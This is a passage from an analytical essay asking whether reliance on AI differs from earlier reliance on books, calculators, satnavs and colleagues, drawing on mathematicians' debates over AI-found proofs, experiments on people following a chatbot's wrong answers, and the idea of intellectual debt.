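Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agrees with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) argues that some mathematicians mainly want to understand things and solve problems to do so, while others mainly want to solve problems and need understanding to do that. He includes himself in the second group and doesn't want to tell them that their attitude is wrong.

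He does agree that people learn from working on a problem whether or not they solve it. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He failed, but he found a pattern by repeatedly taking the differences between successive cubes (1, 8, 27, 64 and so on). When he later met the pattern in class, he understood it much better for having discovered it himself. Nobody needed his work on the theorem, so in this respect it was much like homework. A child who asks a chatbot about the theorem today may learn more facts about it but not discover the pattern in the cubes.

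*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) includes a blunter reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, who makes almost exactly the "nothing is new" argument. He argues that the classification already exceeded what any one mathematician could absorb and that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not digested, so a checked machine proof is just one more tool. The other response, by the postdoctoral researcher M. Levent Doğan, accepts that understanding matters more than results but says that universities have rewarded mathematicians for producing papers for decades.

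Nguyen is right about how mathematicians use theorems. But someone who quotes the classification without having understood it is usually relying on people who have understood their own parts of it. His argument also depends on it not mattering if nobody has understood it. He comes close to saying this when he calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury".

### A counterexample explained afterwards

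People can also come to understand an AI's result after it appears. On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the company's model Claude Fable with work that led to the answer.

The conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The conjecture is that if such a map always sends nearby points to different places, it sends all points to different places. The counterexample takes three numbers and sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point. Anyone can check this with school algebra. If the inputs are x, y and z, the third output is 2x − 3x²y − x³z. For the second point this is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is 0, and the other two points also give 0.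 Confirming that the map always sends nearby points to different places takes a longer calculation.

*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), an entry dated the day of the announcement, checked the result with Isabelle, another proof checker. By then the counterexample was certainly correct, but it looked like a fluke. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao calculates that 1,299 quantities had to cancel out, although a typical polynomial of that size has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He writes that it "appears like a massive miracle".

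Tao published his post the day after the announcement, when people had already found a geometric explanation. He reworked it to rely on as few unexplained coincidences as he could. The main idea is to treat the map as multiplying a linear expression, such as x − 1, by a quadratic, such as (x − 2)(x − 3), to get a cubic. Someone who sees only the cubic cannot tell which factor was the linear one, because it could also have been x − 2 or x − 3. Three different inputs therefore give the same output. But a small change to the inputs moves the root 1 only slightly, say to 1.01, so it remains clear which root belongs to the linear factor. Nearby inputs therefore give different outputs, as the conjecture requires.

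This leaves some technical work. For example, doubling the linear factor and halving the quadratic doesn't change their product, so Tao adds a condition that rules this out. He must then find a three-dimensional slice of all these inputs that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. One type of slice works, though he admits he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for why. He also used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of his calculations, so AI helped with the explanation as well as the discovery.

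Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen tried to explain the formula in another way in *Jacobian Conjecture*. They explain which combinations of x, y and z appear in it, but call the coefficients an open problem. Tao's construction produces those coefficients, up to a simple change of variables, so the remaining gap seems smaller than their paper suggests.

This was an unusually favourable case, however. The counterexample fits on three lines, it settled a famous question, and some very good mathematicians wanted to know how it worked. Someone like Tao may take much longer to get to a long proof of a less famous result, especially if it appears on the same day as hundreds of others.

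### Results that nobody has understood yet

Before AI, a mathematician who asked enough people about a theorem could normally find someone who understood the proof, or several people who each understood part of it. Now a computer can check a result before anybody understands it. The Jacobian counterexample was such a result for a day at most. The Navier–Stokes proof may have been one for longer, although some specialists have probably understood more of it than its write-up conveys.

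The four colour theorem is a closer precedent for relying on AI than the classification of finite simple groups, because people had written and understood the parts of the classification even though nobody had read it all. Mathematicians have accepted the four colour theorem since 1976 although no person has followed every case of its proof by hand, so their trust in it has rested partly on a computer.

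But Appel and Haken knew why their list of arrangements was enough, and what the computer had to establish about each one. A student who learns the plan of their proof, without checking any of the cases, will know much of why four colours suffice. The computer did a very long calculation to carry out an idea people already had. In 2026, AI can supply the idea as well, and a proof checker can confirm that it works even if nobody understands it.

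## What AI dependence shares with earlier dependence, and where it differs

In all six cases, people relied on other people's work long before AI. The cases differ in how much people still had to do themselves when they used the earlier source, and in whether anyone has compared AI with that source.

| Case | What people took from others | What they still had to do | What they can now hand to AI | Has anyone compared AI with the earlier source? |
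|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books and popular history | An author's facts and argument | Find the relevant parts, follow the argument and apply it to their own question | The selection, the comparison and the answer | Not with books. A school experiment compared an LLM with note-taking |
| Research papers | A reference, or someone else's account of a paper | Find a real paper that seemed to fit the claim | The summary, the claim and the reference | Partly. One study compared LLM summaries with experts' summaries, but not what readers learned |
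| Web search and Wikipedia | Facts and ready-made summaries | Choose search terms, then compare and combine pages | The comparison and the write-up | Yes, in several experiments |
| Code | Short snippets | Find a snippet, judge it and fit it into their program | Nearly everything, including the testing | Yes, for both security and learning |
| Homework | Answers from classmates or websites | Find someone who had the answer | Any answer, even to a question the teacher has just made up | Only with a textbook and notes, not with copied answers |
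| Mathematical proofs | Theorems that other people had proved | Find out which theorems to trust, and think of their own proofs | The idea and the proof | No |

AI has changed least for a pupil who already copied all her homework, because she wasn't getting any practice from it anyway. It can take over far more of the work of a programmer or a mathematician, who used to borrow one piece of a solution and work out the rest.

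AI also seems newer when compared with earlier tools than when compared with people. No earlier tool could write an essay, but a clever older sister could. Unlike the sister, AI will do it at any hour, on any subject, for almost nothing.

### Notebooks and extended minds

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the extended mind thesis in 1998. Their example was Otto, a man with a failing memory who writes addresses in a notebook and looks them up later. They argued that the notebook counts as part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for other people. If a notebook can be part of a mind, a chatbot might seem to be just a more capable notebook.

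In the original account, an object counts as part of someone's mind only if it is reliably available, easy to use and automatically trusted, as Otto trusts his notebook without checking it. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that the trust condition is a difficulty for LLMs, which often sound confident when they are wrong. A sensible user checks a chatbot's answers, so for her the chatbot fails that condition. ChatGPT comes closer to meeting it for a student who believes everything it tells her. Even if a chatbot does become part of someone's mind, then, this doesn't show that she is using it well.

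Clark does not recommend that sort of trust. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he has applied the extended mind to generative AI and calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", habits that help people choose which thinking to delegate. In *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?* (Pillay, 2026), an article in TIME, he distinguishes delegating to an AI system from cooperating with it. He thinks that at best, a person's questions improve the answers, which then improve the next questions. He says of AI that "it's not quite a person, but it certainly isn't a notebook", and compares working with it to being in a long-term couple or a sports team. So even though Clark sees tool use as natural to people, he thinks this relationship is unusual.

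Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert, who wrote the 2016 review of cognitive offloading, also spoke to TIME. Risko said that offloading is "starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours". Gilbert was more sceptical, saying that people made similar predictions about Google and television, and that anyone who repeats them needs a very good argument for why this time is different. He accepts that technology can reduce people's incentive to use an ability, as maps did with memorising routes, but doubts that it changes the ability itself.

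Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) come to a similar view by separating skills from basic cognitive abilities. They think the worry about particular skills is justified. But basic abilities seem hard to change, since people who do brain training improve at the tasks they practise and hardly at anything else. If training does so little to improve these abilities, a lack of practice may do them little harm. This inference is reasonable but not certain, because some things, such as eyesight, are hard to improve but easy to damage. Even if it is correct, a student could keep a good memory and still never learn to write an argument.

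### What calculators left to the pupil

People usually point to calculators to reassure others about AI. When calculators began entering classrooms in the 1970s, critics feared that pupils would depend on them and forget their arithmetic. *A new kind of cognitive tool* (Kelly and Burkell, 2025) cites a survey by the magazine *Mathematics Teacher* in which 72% of respondents opposed giving calculators to seventh graders.

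This fear seems to have been mostly wrong. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, one by Hembree and Dessart (1986) of 79 classroom studies and one by Ellington (2003) of 54. In both, using calculators improved pupils' ability to calculate and solve problems. The implications for unaided skill depend on whether pupils were tested without calculators, as students in the Turkish experiment were tested without their chatbots.

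The pupils also still did much of the work. Suppose a school has to transport 310 pupils in coaches with 48 seats each. A calculator will show that 310 ÷ 48 is about 6.46, but the pupil has to decide to divide, and then notice that six coaches would leave some people behind, so the school needs seven. She has usually also learned to divide on paper before she is allowed to use a calculator. A chatbot can work out that the school needs seven coaches from the question exactly as the teacher wrote it.

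Kelly and Burkell contrast calculators, which do a small routine part of a task, with satnavs, which do most or all of it. The evidence on satnavs is less reassuring. A 2024 review by Miola and colleagues found that people who rely more on GPS tend to know their surroundings less well and rate their sense of direction lower. The influence seems to run both ways, since people who are bad at finding their way have more reason to use GPS. But Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which habitual GPS users' spatial memory declined faster over three years. New drivers who rely on GPS may never learn to find their way without it.

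A student who asks a chatbot to check her spelling is using it rather like a calculator, and one who asks for a whole essay is using it more like a satnav. Kelly and Burkell think AI differs fundamentally from both, because it can do work that would otherwise exercise critical and creative thinking. They may be right that no earlier tool did this, but they also describe navigation as involving planning, problem-solving and decision-making, so AI isn't the first tool to take over complex thinking. And the pupil whose sister wrote her essays missed the same writing practice as a student who gets essays from a chatbot.

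Research on digital technology more broadly gives the optimists some support. Margondai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies, with more than 400,000 older adults, which found a lower risk of cognitive impairment among people who used digital technology. But people whose memory is failing may stop using computers, which could explain some of the difference. Also, unlike AI, most of this technology could not compose anything.

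### Offloading and outsourcing

In *Offloading?*, the education researcher Kirschner argues that people misuse the term "cognitive offloading" when they apply it to AI. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 on paper might write down 340 and 68, then add them to get 408. Kirschner calls this offloading, because the paper stores the numbers while she does the thinking. He calls it outsourcing if she hands over the thinking itself, and he believes this is what people mostly do with AI.

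The distinction is useful, but it does not separate AI from earlier tools. Kirschner first lists calculators among the tools that support thinking without replacing it, but a few paragraphs later he gives them as an example of outsourcing, along with satnavs and phones that store numbers. If using these tools is outsourcing, people were doing it decades before ChatGPT. He then writes that AI "simply scales this effect to much more complex forms of thinking", which describes a difference in degree.

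His better argument is about who makes the decisions. A calculator's user chooses the operation, whereas an AI system can choose the operations, the relevant facts and the order of the argument. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coin the word "midtended" for thinking that falls between what a person intends and what an outside process contributes. For example, a writer starts a sentence, and a chatbot suggests an ending that she had not thought of but immediately recognises as what she wanted to say. It is hard to tell how much of the finished sentence is her idea. A good editor can have the same effect, but few people have an editor available for every sentence.

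Carrigan, who blogs about academic life, objects that calling something "cognitive outsourcing" is a judgement about how someone used a technology. The term implies that using the technology stops people from developing skills, which only some uses do. Kirschner's own examples support the objection. He says that a student who asks AI to criticise her draft still does the thinking, while one who asks it to write the draft does not, although both may be using the same chatbot. Education International's *AI and cognitive offloading* instead distinguishes beneficial from harmful offloading, and reports that unstructured use of AI tends to be the harmful kind.

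Philosophers have asked what a person could never hand over to a tool, however good it is. In *Extended Virtue Epistemology*, Pritchard accepts that someone can gain knowledge through a process that runs partly outside her head, but argues that intellectual virtue can extend into tools only within limits. *Extended Cognition and the AI Challenge to Higher Education*, the abstract of an April 2026 talk, applies a similar idea to students. AI may come to feel as natural to them as their own memory, but they cannot offload the character traits that make someone a good thinker. For instance, a chatbot that lists objections to a student's argument cannot make her care whether the argument is sound.

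This is a good reason to teach students to reason even if a machine reasons better, but it does not show that AI is a new kind of threat to their character. Kant's man who paid others to think for him had the same weakness.

### Following a chatbot that is wrong

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that AI dependence differs in kind from earlier dependence. It distinguishes cognitive surrender from offloading, in which people keep thinking while they use the tool.

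The tests for surrender used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents.

The first experiment worked as follows:

1. In a laboratory, 359 people tried to solve seven such puzzles. Of these, 121 had no help, and 238 had a chatbot based on GPT-4o that they could consult or ignore.
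2. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random. About half of its answers were wrong.
3. It gave a short explanation each time, and presented wrong answers with confidence.
4. People typed in their own final answer, so they could always reject the chatbot's.

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. Those with a chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without one.

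In another experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some people 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. Here the comparison without a chatbot comes from a single puzzle per person. The table gives the share of correct answers in both experiments:

| Experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
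| Later experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Later experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Rewards and feedback raised the rate at which people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers from 20% to 42%, and Shaw and Nave conclude that such measures reduce surrender. But people given rewards and feedback also did much better without the chatbot. The gap between working alone and having a wrong chatbot went from about 12 percentage points to about 19, although the figure for working alone is less precise because it rests on one puzzle each.

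The effect also persisted under time pressure. With 30 seconds per puzzle, people who used the chatbot at least twice answered 71% of puzzles correctly when it was right and 12% when it was wrong. In all three experiments combined, people who trusted AI more were more affected by whether the chatbot was right, and people who did better on a short intelligence test were less affected.

### How much of this is surrender?

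Wrong answers from the chatbot clearly did harm, but less than the 80% figure suggests. In the first experiment, people got 54% of the puzzles wrong without a chatbot and 68.5% wrong with one that gave wrong answers. Since the chatbot gave the answer people tend to think of first, many who followed it would probably have made the same mistake alone.

Shaw and Nave also infer surrender from the final answer. They count it as surrender when someone follows a wrong chatbot, and as offloading when someone rejects it and gets the puzzle right. But a person may have worked on the puzzle for a minute, arrived at the wrong answer of 10 cents, and then asked the chatbot, which agreed. They would count her as having surrendered, even though she thought about the problem and made an honest mistake.

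Relying on the chatbot was arguably reasonable. If half of its answers are right, the first experiment's results average out to about 51% correct, compared with 46% for people working alone. At the rates in the table, access to the chatbot would raise people's scores as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be rational, as Hardwig argued about deferring to experts.

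The experiments show that people often accept a confident chatbot's wrong answer, but they don't show that this behavior is new. The comparison group worked unaided, and no group got a wrong answer from a person or a web page. People might have accepted the same wrong answer from a classmate.

A better test would show everyone the same wrong answer and explanation, but tell some people it came from a chatbot, some that it came from another participant, and the rest that it came from a website. If all three groups followed it equally often, the term "cognitive surrender" would describe a habit that predates AI. Programmers who pasted insecure code and scholars who repeated other people's misquotations had already done something similar.

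Research on advice offers mixed evidence about what such a test might find. Shaw and Nave cite Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), who found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's in structured tasks. If this applies to chatbots, the classmate would have persuaded fewer people. They also cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who found that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. Participants in the first experiment got no feedback, so they had little chance to lose trust in the chatbot.

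Both studies predate ChatGPT, and a system that explains its answers in fluent prose may persuade people more than one that only produces a number. But if the only difference is that people trust a chatbot more than they trust a person, that is a difference in degree. Zana Buçinca, who studies how people work with AI, told TIME that over-relying on ready-made solutions is part of human psychology and not unique to AI.

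### Made-to-order answers on every subject

A chatbot can answer a reader's own question, while a book is limited to the questions its author had in mind. This is new for a tool, but tutors, librarians and colleagues have always done it. When Thurston asked mathematicians at Berkeley about a theorem, they answered exactly what he had asked. Chatbots differ from such colleagues in degree, but the difference is large, because most people had no such colleague and those who did couldn't ask forty questions in an evening.

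AI can also leave people with very little to do, and in this respect autopilots are a closer precedent than calculators. Margondai and colleagues cite aviation research in which automation left pilots' manual skills mostly intact but weakened the mental skills they needed to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues examined endoscopists who had begun to use AI routinely in colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without it, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before they started using AI. Margondai and colleagues caution that the study included only 19 doctors, the patients differed between the two periods, and other measures of detection did not fall significantly. The study also concerns AI that helps doctors examine images, not a chatbot. Still, it suggests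 that experienced professionals might lose skills too, again probably from lack of practice.

The homework studies suggest that people outsource their thinking in the same way as before, but much more often when answers take almost no effort to get. This matters more because one chatbot can help with nearly every subject. A pupil who got her maths answers from a friend may still have had to write her own history essay because the friend was bad at history. She can now hand both to a chatbot, which may help to explain why AI users in the Chinese study lost marks in subjects as different as politics and maths.

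Encyclopaedias and Google also covered every subject, but readers still had to notice who had written what. Someone who relies on a single source for everything gets less practice in deciding whom to trust on which subject, and may carry trust from one subject to another. Margondai and colleagues describe AI's abilities as "jagged", with expert performance on some well-defined tasks and surprising failures elsewhere, so a chatbot's excellent code is poor evidence that its legal advice is sound. People make this mistake with clever friends too, so the difference is again one of degree.

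### Nobody behind the answer

Some of a chatbot's answers have no accountable author, and a precedent for this is harder to find. An anonymous web page comes closest, but somebody wrote it and may have had evidence for it, and a determined reader could perhaps find that person and ask.

Whether anyone has the evidence for a chatbot's answer can depend on the question. If a student asks why there are tides, the chatbot will give an explanation that physicists worked out long ago. People have the evidence for it, and she doesn't know who they are, like a programmer who reads an uncredited snippet. But suppose she asks whether a minor medieval battle changed the price of wool in a nearby town, and the chatbot produces a plausible account that no historian has proposed. If she believes it, Hardwig's chain doesn't lead to anyone with the evidence, because nobody has it.

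People have always made things up too. But a historian of the Middle Ages who invents a wool crisis either knows she has no evidence or could find out by thinking about where she got the idea. She can also lose her job over it. A company that sells a chatbot has a reputation to protect, but it can only test how well the chatbot does on average. Nobody at the company has read or vouched for the chatbot's answer about wool.

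Scientific instruments may be another precedent, because people trust a thermometer without anyone vouching for each reading. But a thermometer measures only temperature, and its manufacturer can check it against known temperatures. No one can check a chatbot that way for every question someone might ask.

Of the five proposed differences, this one is most plausibly a difference in kind. It applies mainly to unchecked answers that go beyond what people have already worked out. For everyday facts, a chatbot is more like an anonymous web page. A machine-checked proof is a different kind of exception, because a computer has verified it even if no person understands it.

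### When everyone asks the same source

Before AI, a few sources already influenced many people. Generations of pupils learned from the same textbooks, and insecure snippets from Stack Overflow ended up in many Android apps. The main risk with a chatbot is the same. If the source is wrong, everyone who relies on it can make the same mistake.

Relying on the same AI can harm a group even when it helps each member. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question. If each thinks independently and has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. If they all follow one chatbot that is right 90% of the time, each voter does much better than before, but the majority is right only 90% of the time.

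Real voters were never that independent. They read the same newspapers and talked to each other, so the 98% was never achievable. People also use chatbots from several companies, although those chatbots may make the same mistakes if they were trained on the same texts. The calculation therefore describes an old problem that AI could make worse.

Shared errors may be harder to notice with AI than with books. When two pupils copy from the same encyclopaedia, their teacher can tell from the identical sentences. If they ask the same chatbot instead, they may hand in different sentences that contain the same mistake, and the teacher may take them for two independent accounts that agree. On the other hand, a company that discovers an error can correct its chatbot for all users, which nobody could do with a textbook already in thousands of schools.

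### Intellectual debt

In *Intellectual Debt After Generative AI*, O'Sullivan (2026) looks at what happens to institutions when many people rely on answers they do not understand. The idea of a debt comes from the programmer Ward Cunningham, who in 1992 compared releasing hurried code to borrowing money. The company gets its software sooner, and the interest is the time programmers spend working around the code's faults until somebody fixes them.

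In 2019, the law scholar Jonathan Zittrain extended the metaphor to knowledge, using "intellectual debt" for what builds up when people find that something works before they know why. Companies sold aspirin for most of a century before anyone could explain how it relieves pain. Zittrain thought that machine learning would make this debt grow faster, because it can make useful predictions that nobody can explain.

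Intellectual debt is therefore older than chatbots, and it can be worth having. In 1920, few people with a headache would have wanted to wait for an explanation of how aspirin worked before taking it. O'Sullivan argues that people now take on this debt more routinely. A hospital that bought a prediction system before ChatGPT had to choose it, fit it into its work and decide what to use it for. Now anyone who has to write something can use a chatbot and take on a little debt without really deciding to.

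The metaphor covers two different situations. In one, nobody has an explanation, as when people took aspirin without anyone knowing how it worked. A mathematical result that AI has found and nobody has explained is more like this. In the other, one person lacks an understanding that other people have. A student who hands in an essay on the causes of the First World War that she does not understand has missed something she could have learned, but plenty of historians understand it, so the world's knowledge stays the same.

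Essays such as hers can still harm other people. Teachers and employers treat a good essay or report as a sign that its writer understands the subject, and O'Sullivan asks what happens when that sign is no longer reliable. Suppose a teacher receives 100 good essays. If 5 pupils got someone else to write theirs, a good essay is still strong evidence of understanding. If 60 did, it is weak evidence about any pupil, and the 40 who did the work without AI have lost a way to prove what they know. Copied essays have always had this effect, but teachers could mostly ignore it while copying was rare.

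The larger risk is that fewer people will become experts. Buçinca points out that people who expect humans to supervise AI assume that those humans will have enough expertise to tell when it is wrong. But people become experts through effort that AI now makes it easy to skip, which is why she says "we're killing the path to become an expert". The decline of Stack Overflow suggests that the supply of shared knowledge can shrink in a similar way.

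Neither development is inevitable. A chatbot can also explain things to people who had no teacher, and employers can test what applicants know instead of reading their reports. People can also sometimes explain an AI's result soon after it appears, as mathematicians began to do with the Jacobian counterexample within about a day. But they could do so because they had spent years working through mathematics themselves, most of them before any machine could do it for them.
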